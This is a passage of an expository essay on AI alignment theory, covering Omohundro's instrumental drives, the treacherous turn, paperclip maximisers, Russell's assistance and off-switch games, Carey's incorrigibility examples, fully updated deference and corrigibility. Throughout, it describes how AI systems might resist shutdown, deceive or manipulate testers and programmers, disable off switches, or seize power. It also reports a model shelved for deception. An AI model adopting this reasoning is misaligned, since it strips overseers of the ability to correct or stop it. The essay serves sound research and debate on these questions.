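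The thesis therefore shows that a brilliant machine could have a terrible goal, but not that it probably will. The case that it probably will depends on the claim that human values are complicated, which gets much less attention in the paper. Bostrom says that a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. That is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand, since "calculate pi" takes one line of code and nobody has managed to define human welfare in code. It is less obvious for a machine that learns its goals from examples.

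### Omohundro's chess robot

Good had assumed that an ultraintelligent machine would guard its off switch, and Vinge that a confined one would want to get out. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro supplied the missing reason, using the example of a robot with the seemingly harmless goal of playing chess. As Omohundro (2009) explains in *AGI-08 Talk*, once someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess. This is a very bad outcome by the robot's own standards, so it will try to prevent it, even if it doesn't fear death or resent its owner.

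Similar reasoning leads the robot to protect its goal, since a future version that preferred checkers would play less chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro says the robot will behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless people design it very carefully.

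He reached this conclusion by arguing that self-improving systems will turn into consistent maximisers of expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself would find such flaws and remove them. Bostrom is less convinced by this step. He points out that inconsistent beliefs do little harm to an agent that never meets anyone clever enough to exploit them, and that removing them takes effort. However, instrumental convergence can hold without perfect consistency, because the robot only has to look ahead far enough to see that it can't play chess while it is off.

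The need to look ahead also answers one common objection. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) reads Omohundro as making a claim about the kinds of AI we already have. His argument would be wrong about ordinary chess programs, because they search through board positions, none of which represents the plug being pulled. Omohundro invites the misreading by saying that his argument covers all the systems discussed at the conference where he spoke, but he means what they would become once they were "sufficiently powerful" and could model the effects of their actions on the world.

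Omohundro defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, so the definition allows for designers to prevent it. *AI prediction case study 5* divides his thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence in his paper for the weak claim, but an argument that takeover is the likely result needs something closer to the strong claim.

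Bostrom's version falls between the two. He says many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same instrumental goals across a wide range of final goals and situations, but he also lists circumstances in which they would not. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it with little effort, or whose equally powerful competitors have already taken what there is. The case for unlimited expansion is therefore clearest for a machine that has no rivals, so it depends considerably on the decisive strategic advantage as well as on instrumental convergence.

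### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that testing an AI while it is weak may not expose bad goals, because a weak AI with such goals would cooperate, and would cooperate better as it got smarter, until it was strong enough to strike. Yudkowsky and colleagues had already written that unsafe AIs might "actively mimic safe benevolence" to avoid being destroyed. Even earlier, in Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, which lukeprog includes in his timeline, a computer program fakes its own death so it can grow in secret.

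A machine can turn against people without having secretly planned to all along. In Bostrom's 2012 paper, a machine that wants to calculate pi may cooperate with people simply because cooperation gets it more decimals. If its situation changes and it expects to calculate more decimals by destroying humanity, it will stop cooperating. The machine also doesn't have to care about its own survival. It might let its programmers shut it down if it expected them to build a successor with a similar goal.

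Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of good goals, because a machine with bad goals would pass too. However, there should be a period when a machine is clever enough to try to deceive its testers but not to succeed, and its clumsy attempts would give people a warning. This period may be too short to be of much use if ability jumps suddenly, but people have a much better chance of noticing the attempts if ability rises over several years.

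### Paperclips

The paperclip machine that Russell mentions first appeared in Bostrom's 2003 paper, where it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) starts the story earlier, when the machine has only roughly human ability. At that stage it might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or begin to manufacture them. None of this is alarming, and the machine is in much the same position as Wiener's bottle factory. Each later step depends on a different premise:

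| Step in the story | Premise that supports it | What happens if the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| The machine quickly becomes far more capable than people | Sudden jump | It remains a manufacturer for years, and people have time to notice the problem |
| Its goal is still paperclips | Orthogonality | Greater intelligence leads it to a better goal |
| The goal gives no weight to people | Complicated values | The designers include what matters, and it makes a sensible number of clips |
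| It gathers materials and resists interference | Instrumental convergence | It stops when somebody tells it to |
| It passes its safety tests | Treacherous turn | The tests expose it while it is weak |
| Nobody can stop it | Decisive strategic advantage | People or rival machines shut it down |

The bottle factory's goal has the same defect as the paperclip machine's, since both maximise a product without regard to anything else. The paperclip machine destroys the world, rather than bankrupting its owner as the factory does, entirely because of the other premises. A wrong purpose is dangerous on this scale only in a very powerful machine, so Bostrom still relies on an account of where the power comes from.

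Bostrom argues that a machine told to make a limited number of paperclips may not stop when it reaches that number, because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. He considers a goal of exactly 32 in his 2012 paper and one million in *Superintelligence*.

Suppose the machine's utility function gives 1 if there are a million good paperclips and 0 if there are not. It has made what looks like a million, and it is 99.9% sure of the number. If it stops now, its expected utility is 0.999. Suppose it can also recount the clips, and that a recount catches nine out of ten mistakes and lets the machine correct them. Its expected utility after one recount is

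0.999 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.9999

and a second, equally good recount raises this to 0.99999. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, and the function gives the machine nothing else to care about. It therefore keeps counting, and acquires more resources so that it can count better. Burden and colleagues describe the end point as a planet-sized machine for counting paperclips, though they stress that such an outcome is not guaranteed.

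The limit fails because it caps the number of clips but not the effort the machine may spend on maximising the probability that it has made them. As Bostrom says, his argument works only if the machine's goal gives it no reason to avoid further checking. If its utility function subtracts 0.0001 for each recount, the machine will do the first, which gains 0.0009, but not the second, which would gain only 0.00009.

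Penalising very wide-ranging effects on the world may be an easy repair for the paperclip example, and Bostrom accepts that such a goal could give a different result. But the designers then have to specify which effects to penalise and how heavily, and a penalty on recounts does not cover a machine that builds a better camera instead. Writing the penalty correctly therefore involves much of the original difficulty of specifying what people value. The repair also shows how much the example depends on a machine that pursues even the smallest gain in expected utility, since a person given the same order would probably stop after counting the clips twice.

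## Russell's value alignment problem and its mathematical models

In November 2014 the website Edge ran a discussion of Lanier's essay on the "myth" of AI. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, complained that many contributors were answering weak arguments, such as those based on the steady growth of computing power or on machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil, and ignoring the better arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom. His title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell granted that this story proves nothing about AI.

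Russell was not worried about "spooky emergent consciousness" but about machines becoming very good at choosing actions with high expected utility, where the utility function presumably comes from a human designer. This creates a problem in two parts:

1. The utility function may not match the values of the human race, which are very hard to pin down.
2. Any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

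Part 2 is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. It makes part 1 much more serious, because people could tolerate a wrong utility function if the machine let them replace it.

Russell also gave a reason to expect that optimising the wrong function would have very bad results. If a system optimises over many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. The delivery robot damaged a flower bed because its function left out flowers. Russell's claim is stronger, since a robot with more options might use up everything its function leaves out for even a slight gain.

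Russell wanted researchers to change the goal of their field from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values", and to treat alignment as part of their ordinary work, as fusion researchers treat containment. He did not call for limits on basic research.

### The name and the word "value"

It is unclear who coined the term "value alignment". A staff member at Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls that Russell suggested it to them in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. Russell, when asked about this at an event, said he had not coined it. MIRI's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Russell's comment appeared on 14 November. These dates fit the staff member's recollection but don't settle who coined the term. MIRI dropped the word "value"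 because it didn't want people to think that learning human values was the whole problem.

The word "value" has caused other misunderstandings. Critics have asked Russell whose values he plans to put into the machines, and what gives him the right to choose them. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* reprints Russell's answer from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. By value, Russell means roughly what the technical term "utility" means, a measure of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". He wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, if necessary with a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth. He doesn't want to install a moral code, and says that "putting in values" is the mistake to avoid, because getting them slightly wrong could be catastrophic. He also thinks machines could resolve most moral dilemmas wrongly without endangering humanity.

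This answers the charge that Russell wants to impose his own ethics, but people's preferences still conflict. Russell accepts that a machine whose actions affect several people must make trade-offs between those people's interests, and says the United Nations and Microsoft must do the same.

### The standard model and the three principles

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which researchers consider a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective, such as a goal, a cost function or a reward function, and the machine works out how to achieve it.

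Russell says it was a mistake to apply a sensible definition of human intelligence to machines, because people are entitled to pursue their own objectives but machines should pursue ours. The standard model works for chess, where the rules define winning exactly, but outside the laboratory we can rarely state an objective completely. His example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. It is usually designed to maximise clicks, and he says it learns to change its users so that their clicks become easier to predict.

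*Human Compatible* proposes three principles for building machines differently:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

AI researchers have accepted since the 1980s that machines can't be certain about the state of the world. Russell finds it unclear why most of them did not extend this uncertainty to the objective, as principle 2 does.

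Part of the reason may be that uncertainty about the objective makes no difference to a machine that cannot learn more about it. Suppose a robot thinks its owner values tea at either 4 or 8, with equal probability, and coffee at 5. It will make tea, just like a robot that is certain tea is worth 6. But if the robot can ask, it will make tea when the answer is 8 and coffee when the answer is 4. Asking raises the average value to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5, which gives the uncertain robot a reason to ask that the certain robot lacks.

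### What happens to the things left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) later turned Russell's point about omitted variables into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a "proxy" utility function that includes only some of them. Limited resources force the robot to make trade-offs.

Suppose a town has 12 million to spend on roads (x), schools (y) and clean water (z). Its true utility is ln x + ln y + ln z, so each extra million spent on a service adds less than the one before. The town spends 2 million on roads, 2 million on schools and 4 million on water, leaving 4 million unspent. The mayor asks a machine to manage the budget but mentions only roads and schools, so the machine maximises ln x + ln y. Suppose the machine spends the unspent money first.

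| Roads, schools, water | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 4 (4 unspent) | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |
| 5.99, 5.99, 0.02 | 3.58 | −0.33 |

At first the machine improves the town's budget until it reaches the best possible one. It then starts taking money from water, and true utility falls without limit as z approaches zero. The last step in the table adds 0.03 to the proxy but lowers true utility by 2.27. The mayor would see the proxy rise throughout.

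Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that something similar happens with any incomplete proxy, however the robot optimises it, if two conditions hold. One is that a world pushed too far in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable. This condition fails if roads, schools and water are perfect substitutes, so that true utility is x + y + z. The town's utility is then 12 however the machine divides the money.

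The other condition is that something the proxy leaves out can fall far enough to do serious harm. If a law keeps water spending at 1 or above, the machine stops at (5.5, 5.5, 1), where true utility is 3.41, worse than under the best budget but better than under the original one. The theorem therefore shows that disaster is guaranteed in the long run if something left out of the objective can fall that far and nothing stops the machine from reducing it, not that every incomplete objective leads to disaster.

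The result also doesn't establish how soon this happens. In the example, the town remains better off than at the start until water spending falls below about 0.48. A machine that stopped at (4, 4, 4) would only have improved things for the town. This is why *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the result among arguments for limiting how hard a system optimises.

The paper offers two remedies. One is to have the robot keep everything the proxy leaves out at its current level. In the town example, water would stay at 4 and the robot would stop at the best budget. But it is hard to build a robot that avoids affecting many things that nobody has listed.

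The person could instead update the proxy as the world changes. At the start, an extra million would do more for roads or schools than for water, so the mayor's proxy is good. At (4, 4, 4) all three matter equally, and the mayor should update it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can guarantee improvement, provided that the robot wastes no resources and does not change the world too quickly for people to react. Wiener had worried about speed for the same reason. The theorem also assumes that the robot will not prevent the person from changing the proxy.

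### Assistance games

The mathematical version of the three principles tries to give the robot a reason to accept such changes. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a formal definition of the value alignment problem as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It consists of

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

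where:

- S is the set of possible states of the world
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions available to the human and the robot
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- Θ is the set of preferences the human might have
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward in state s if the human's preferences are θ
- P₀ is the probability of each combination of starting state and preferences
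- γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards

At the start, chance selects a state and a θ according to P₀. The human sees θ but the robot does not, though both know P₀. In each round they observe the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). A solution is a pair of strategies that maximises the expected total

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

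The robot's reward therefore depends on preferences it can't see, and it can earn more by finding out what they are.

An assistance game differs from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes what people do and infers a reward that would explain it. A robot that adopted the reward it inferred from a person's morning routine would try to get coffee for itself, whereas a robot in an assistance game tries to get coffee for the person. The person also knows that the robot is learning, which gives them a reason to teach it.

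In the paper's example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52, meaning the human slightly prefers paperclips. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the robot assumes that the human is acting alone, it concludes only that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot concludes that the two are equally good and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 on their own output and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that behaving like an expert working alone is not always the best way to teach a robot.

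They also prove that the robot can act optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about θ, rather than the whole history. This makes assistance games much easier to solve than most games with hidden information, but they remain hard. *AssistanceZero* (2025) develops a method for larger problems and reports that earlier studies mostly used small grids, at most about ten possible preferences, and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both players to learn near-optimal strategies over repeated interactions.

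The basic game has one human, who sees everything the robot sees. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people, who may then have a reason to mislead it about what they want. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) considers a robot that has information the human lacks. The robot may need to interfere with what the human sees, even though they share the same goal, because doing so can convey that information.

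### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple assistance game to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action, and the person knows how good the action is but the robot does not. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by announcing the action and waiting while the person decides whether to switch it off.

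Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −8 otherwise. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8

If the robot defers to a person who never makes mistakes, the good action goes ahead and the bad one does not, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot leaves the switch alone because the person's decision provides information about whether the action is good. If the person presses the switch, the action must have been bad, and the robot's objective is to avoid actions that are bad for the person.

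The paper proves that deferring to a faultless person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This answers Omohundro's argument in one important case. Unlike the chess robot, a robot that is unsure of its goal may serve that goal better by being switched off.

People do make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

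0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 8 × e = 6 − 9.2e

This is more than 2.8 as long as *e* is below about 0.35. The robot will therefore defer even to a person who is wrong a third of the time. The result changes considerably if the robot is more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Error rate above which the robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|
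| 0.6 | 2.8 | 6 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.008 |

A robot that is 95% sure will bypass anyone who is wrong more than about 4% of the time. A robot that is completely sure has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people are more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

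Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and π′ is how quickly it rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person's decisions follow the action's value closely. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random. The robot defers only if it thinks the person's decisions are better than random ones.

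The paper accepts that a robot should sometimes refuse. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But the robot makes this judgement itself, and if it decides that the adults around it are comparable to toddlers, it should ignore them under the same formula.

A robot is most valuable to the person when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Designers can't solve this problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because such a robot would be of little use. Extra uncertainty reduces the robot's value more when it has more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that uncertainty is necessary for a robot to leave its off switch alone when people make mistakes, but does not find that uncertainty is enough.

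### An error in the robot's model

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the robot's probabilities as subjective beliefs, which can be wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey asks what happens if a programmer has made a mistake in the robot's account of what people might want.

In Carey's game, the person's preferences depend on a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The robot learns about θ from the person's instructions. There is a one-in-ten chance that the programmers have made a sign error, in which case the robot uses 2 + 52θ for the risky action instead.

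The faulty robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes this action whatever it learns about θ. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the person can expect

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

Carey then lets the person tell the robot to shut down before it does the damage, but the faulty robot carries on. Under its formula, no value of θ would make shutting down better than continuing, so it treats the instruction as the person's mistake. The off-switch theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that the robot assigns some probability to the action being bad.

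One fix is to program the robot to obey every shutdown instruction, regardless of what it believes. The person can then expect 0.9 by telling it to take the safe route and then shut down. But if the instruction can't reach the robot on another route, a faulty robot will take that route. Designers could offer the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then it shuts down even when it is working properly. Compensating it for exactly what it loses by shutting down works if avoiding the instruction would leave the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it would leave the robot slightly better off, for example because it can use parts of the button for something else.

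Carey also considers a safeguard that Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed. The robot obeys during a trial period and checks whether its model predicts the person's instructions. If the model predicts badly, the robot obeys from then on. But a robot that mistakes a good action for a bad one, and treats them as the same, will think its predictions are perfect. If the good action is shutting down, the robot may pass its own test and then ignore every instruction to shut down.

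People want an off switch most when something else has already gone wrong, so a switch that works only if the robot's model is right gives them little protection. Carey would like a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that the robot has no reason to remove. Carey thinks such a system could fit into the assistance game framework, and objects only to relying on uncertainty alone. *Human Control* (2023) later sets out four conditions under which an assistance-game robot is "shutdown aligned". Two of these are that people never ask for shutdown when they don't need it, and that the robot knows what they have observed.

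*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether conditional obedience is desirable. It is desirable if the robot's model is good, because the robot then serves people better by correcting their mistakes than by copying them. But a robot with a bad model will correct people just as readily.

### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection does not depend on a programming error. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* begins with a machine that has two theories left about what people want, each with probability one half. The machine sees its programmers reach for the off switch. If it acts on one theory, it has an even chance of being wrong. If it shuts down, people will pursue whatever they really want. The machine should therefore shut down if it thinks people would do reasonably well on their own.

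But it can also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which theory is right, and then act. In the off-switch example, suppose the person is wrong 10% of the time, so that deferring is worth 6 − 0.92 = 5.08. A robot that disabled the switch and then found out for certain whether the action was good would get 6, minus any utility it lost by finding out. It will prefer this if the loss is below 0.92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already named this as an important limitation. In their game, the person's decision about the switch is the only source of information. With other sources, the robot may have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself.

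If the robot learns what people want, they gain from this too. But it may finish learning and still be wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which also includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, imagines a machine with three theories of what people want, all of them wrong: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When its programmers try to stop it from making blue paperclips, it drops that theory. It then finds out that their favourite colour is red and, with nothing left to learn, turns the universe into red paperclips.

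Arbital adds that a sufficiently intelligent machine can predict this. If it expects to want red paperclips after studying people, and expects them to object, it already has a reason to resist shutdown. Its uncertainty then protects people no more than a fixed objective would.

Russell replied that the example assumes its conclusion. The machine ends up certain of a terrible goal only because somebody gave every other goal a probability of zero, and everyone already agrees that a machine with a fixed goal will resist. A proper assistance-game machine starts with very broad beliefs and narrows them gradually, asking permission and acting cautiously. He also pointed out that if watching people is guaranteed to be harmless, the machine does nothing wrong by choosing it.

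Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any rule anyone now knows how to write would leave the machine's best estimate of what people value far from the truth. If somebody found the right rule, the machine would be safe because it had the right goals, but it would still not let people change the rule.

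The town's budget shows that a small probability can lead to a very different result from zero. Suppose the machine assigns a 10% probability to water mattering as much as roads and schools, and cannot learn more. It will maximise ln x + ln y + 0.1 ln z, and spend about 0.57 on water. True utility is then 2.93, far below the best possible but slightly higher than at the start. With a probability of 1%, true utility is about 0.76, and with a probability of zero it falls without limit.

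The difference grows if the machine can learn. The town's complaints will quickly raise a probability of 1%, but they can never raise a probability of zero, because updating a belief on evidence means multiplying it, and zero times any number is zero. Russell is therefore right that broad beliefs can do a lot of good even if they are inaccurate. But somebody has to make them broad enough to include everything that matters, and Carey considers it intractable to reason about every possible world and every possible set of values.

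Russell's other reply is less convincing. He says that if the machine maximises a function that is only 0.1% different from the right one, people still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit. This holds only because he measures the difference by the result. The mayor's proxy was correct about roads and schools, but maximising it still led to disaster.

The off-switch game shows that an uncertain machine can have a reason to accept correction when a machine with a fixed objective has none. Neither critic disputes this, but the game fails as an argument that uncertainty guarantees safety.

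### Russell's position in 2026

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* raises a further, practical difficulty, arguing that the way engineers train most modern AI systems leaves no natural place for uncertainty about human preferences. Russell replied that this is true only of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and that future systems may combine deep learning with methods programmers can control more directly.

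In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell accepts that large language models don't optimise a fixed objective. He thinks they have made matters worse, because developers train them to imitate people, who have goals, and a system that imitates people well is likely to acquire similar goals. A language model might then pursue human goals as its own, like the robot that wants the coffee for itself.

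Air Mail reported in August 2026 that Russell has argued since the 1990s for a relatively straightforward change in how people build AI. He has also become more critical of AI companies. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports his warning that their competition could risk human extinction. In The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, Russell commented "I think it's about time" after OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in autumn 2026 because tests had shown it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned.

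In the same interview, Russell said that he first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). He said people take it to mean building machines that know exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to work by itself.

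## Other definitions of alignment

Russell complains that people misunderstand "alignment". Part of the reason is that researchers have used the word for several different problems since 2014. A system can be aligned under one definition and misaligned under another, and each definition implies a different source of danger.

### Good outcomes

MIRI uses the word "alignment" most broadly. Arbital's *AI alignment* describes the problem as how to develop advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world. "Good" is a placeholder, because people still disagree about what it means. The word "alignment" is meant to evoke pointing a rocket in a particular direction after building it. The article objects to an older name, the "control problem", because it makes it sound as if the rocket is already heading the wrong way and people must wrestle with it. It also objects to "AI safety",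 because bridge engineers have no separate theory of how to build bridges that don't fall down.

This definition covers much more than a machine's goals. Engineers who isolate a machine or limit its abilities also contribute to alignment in this sense if things go well as a result. Arbital's *Value alignment problem* reserves that longer name for the narrower task of producing machines that want to do beneficial things and not harmful ones.

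One of MIRI's example problems helps to explain why it dropped the word "value". The problem is to get an AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, without doing anything disruptive. We don't need a theory of the good life to say what counts as success, but nobody knows how to make a very powerful AI do this and nothing else.

The broad definition, under which an aligned AI is one that produces good outcomes, makes it hard to study whether misalignment causes disasters. Every disaster an AI produces is misalignment by definition, so calling it misalignment doesn't explain how it happened. The definition also counts a machine that aims to kill everyone as aligned, provided that it never escapes confinement.

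### Trying to do what people want

In 2018 the American AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a much narrower definition, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He now calls this intent alignment. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described his typical bad case as a system that works against humanity's aims, perhaps because its goal is to have a lot of paperclips in the long run.

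An aligned AI in this sense can still make mistakes. If it buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned because it was trying to get what the operator wanted. It might also overlook a side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Confining an AI in a secure box does not count as alignment, because the AI's aims still differ from its operator's.

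Christiano's definition fits the view that bad motives are the most urgent danger. On this view, a well-motivated system will make mistakes, but it should want to discover them and should avoid drastic steps until it has, so it is much less likely to cause human extinction. That is plausible for mistakes that somebody notices in time. It is less convincing if the system, while still meeting the definition, gives people new powers faster than they can learn to use them, or persuades them with a bad moral argument that it sincerely believes.

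It can also be hard to tell a mistake from a bad motive. If a machine infers what people want from their behaviour and gets it completely wrong, it is trying to do what they want while pursuing something unrelated. Christiano called his own definition extremely imprecise, partly because it's unclear what "trying" means for an AI.

### Accepting correction

If people can't be sure of a machine's motives, it would help if they could at least correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. They require it to:

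1. tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off
2. avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers
3. repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least report the fault
4. preserve people's ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a more neutral target than specifying everything people value. Even if a corrigible machine has a bad objective, people can change it. On this view, the main danger is a mistake that nobody can undo.

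Most of the 2015 paper concerns a machine with a shutdown button and a two-part utility function. If nobody presses the button, the machine maximises the programmers' first attempt at stating their goals. If somebody presses it, the machine gets a fixed utility *c* for shutting down and less for carrying on. The difficulty is choosing *c*.

Suppose the machine expects a utility of 10 if it keeps operating, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. It can mislead them, which lowers the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Doing either takes effort, so the machine gets 9 if it keeps operating.

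| Machine's choice | Expected utility | If c = 5 | If c = 10 | If c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Mislead the programmers | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Alarm the programmers | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c | 5.4 | 9.9 | 14.4 |

The machine misleads people when *c* is low and alarms them when *c* is high. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. The second behavior could be very dangerous, because a machine that cannot press its own button may do harm to make somebody else press it.

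Setting *c* to 10, the most the machine can get by operating, removes both incentives. But the third requirement is that the machine repair a broken button, and a machine that gets 10 either way has no reason to use any resources on the repair. The paper tries several utility functions but fails to show that any of them meets all its conditions.

The paper also rejects the simpler fix of adding a penalty for deception, because the machine would still have a reason to look for ways of misleading its programmers that the penalty does not cover. It compares adding the penalty to finding that a toaster burns bread and installing a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

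The other fix is to make the machine uncertain about its utility function. Suppose it must maximise people's inner satisfaction, and its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. It might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and still resist when the programmers try to stop it from drugging people. This is an early form of the objection that Yudkowsky, who helped write the paper, makes to assistance games.

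### Principals and agents

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, takes a definition from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent, as a shareholder does to a manager. For LaCroix, an alignment problem can arise when a person delegates a task to an AI and either the AI's objective function differs from the person's true objective or one of them has information the other lacks.

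Economists have found that conflicting aims need not cause trouble between people. In the idealised theory, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes even a selfish agent behave well. But an agent who shares the principal's aims may still do the wrong thing because one of them lacks information.

LaCroix adds that an AI usually has many principals, including its developers, its users and the people it affects, who want different things. A system is therefore aligned only with particular people and only to some degree, so we should ask whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost" rather than whether anyone has solved alignment.

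LaCroix's main example is software that predicts crime. The police want to reduce crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which partly reflect where officers already patrol. It sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods, whose residents have the least power to correct it, and the extra arrests there seem to confirm its predictions.

This harm involves no powerful machine and nothing that resists correction. LaCroix does expect alignment to get harder as systems become more general and affect more people, but presents this as a hypothesis, not a theorem. As a remedy, LaCroix proposes institutions that let people contest how an AI is used, rather than relying on a better algorithm alone.

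LaCroix's definition is too broad, because almost all delegation involves unequal information. Most people can't follow the reasoning of a chess program, or of a machine that is hiding something from them. The definition treats both as the same kind of problem, although only the second is a reason to worry about takeover.

### Choosing an objective and getting a system to adopt it

Evan Hubinger and colleagues popularised the distinction between outer and inner alignment in 2019. They were particularly concerned that training might produce a system that plans towards its own goal, which may differ from the one the training rewarded. Christiano had made a similar point a year earlier using the example of evolution, which optimised humans for reproductive fitness but didn't make them aim to maximise it.

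LaCroix matches outer alignment to the problem of wrong objectives and inner alignment to the problem of unequal information. The second match is doubtful. If engineers find out exactly what the robot that learned to seek green doors is seeking, they are no longer missing any information, but the robot will keep seeking green doors until they retrain it.

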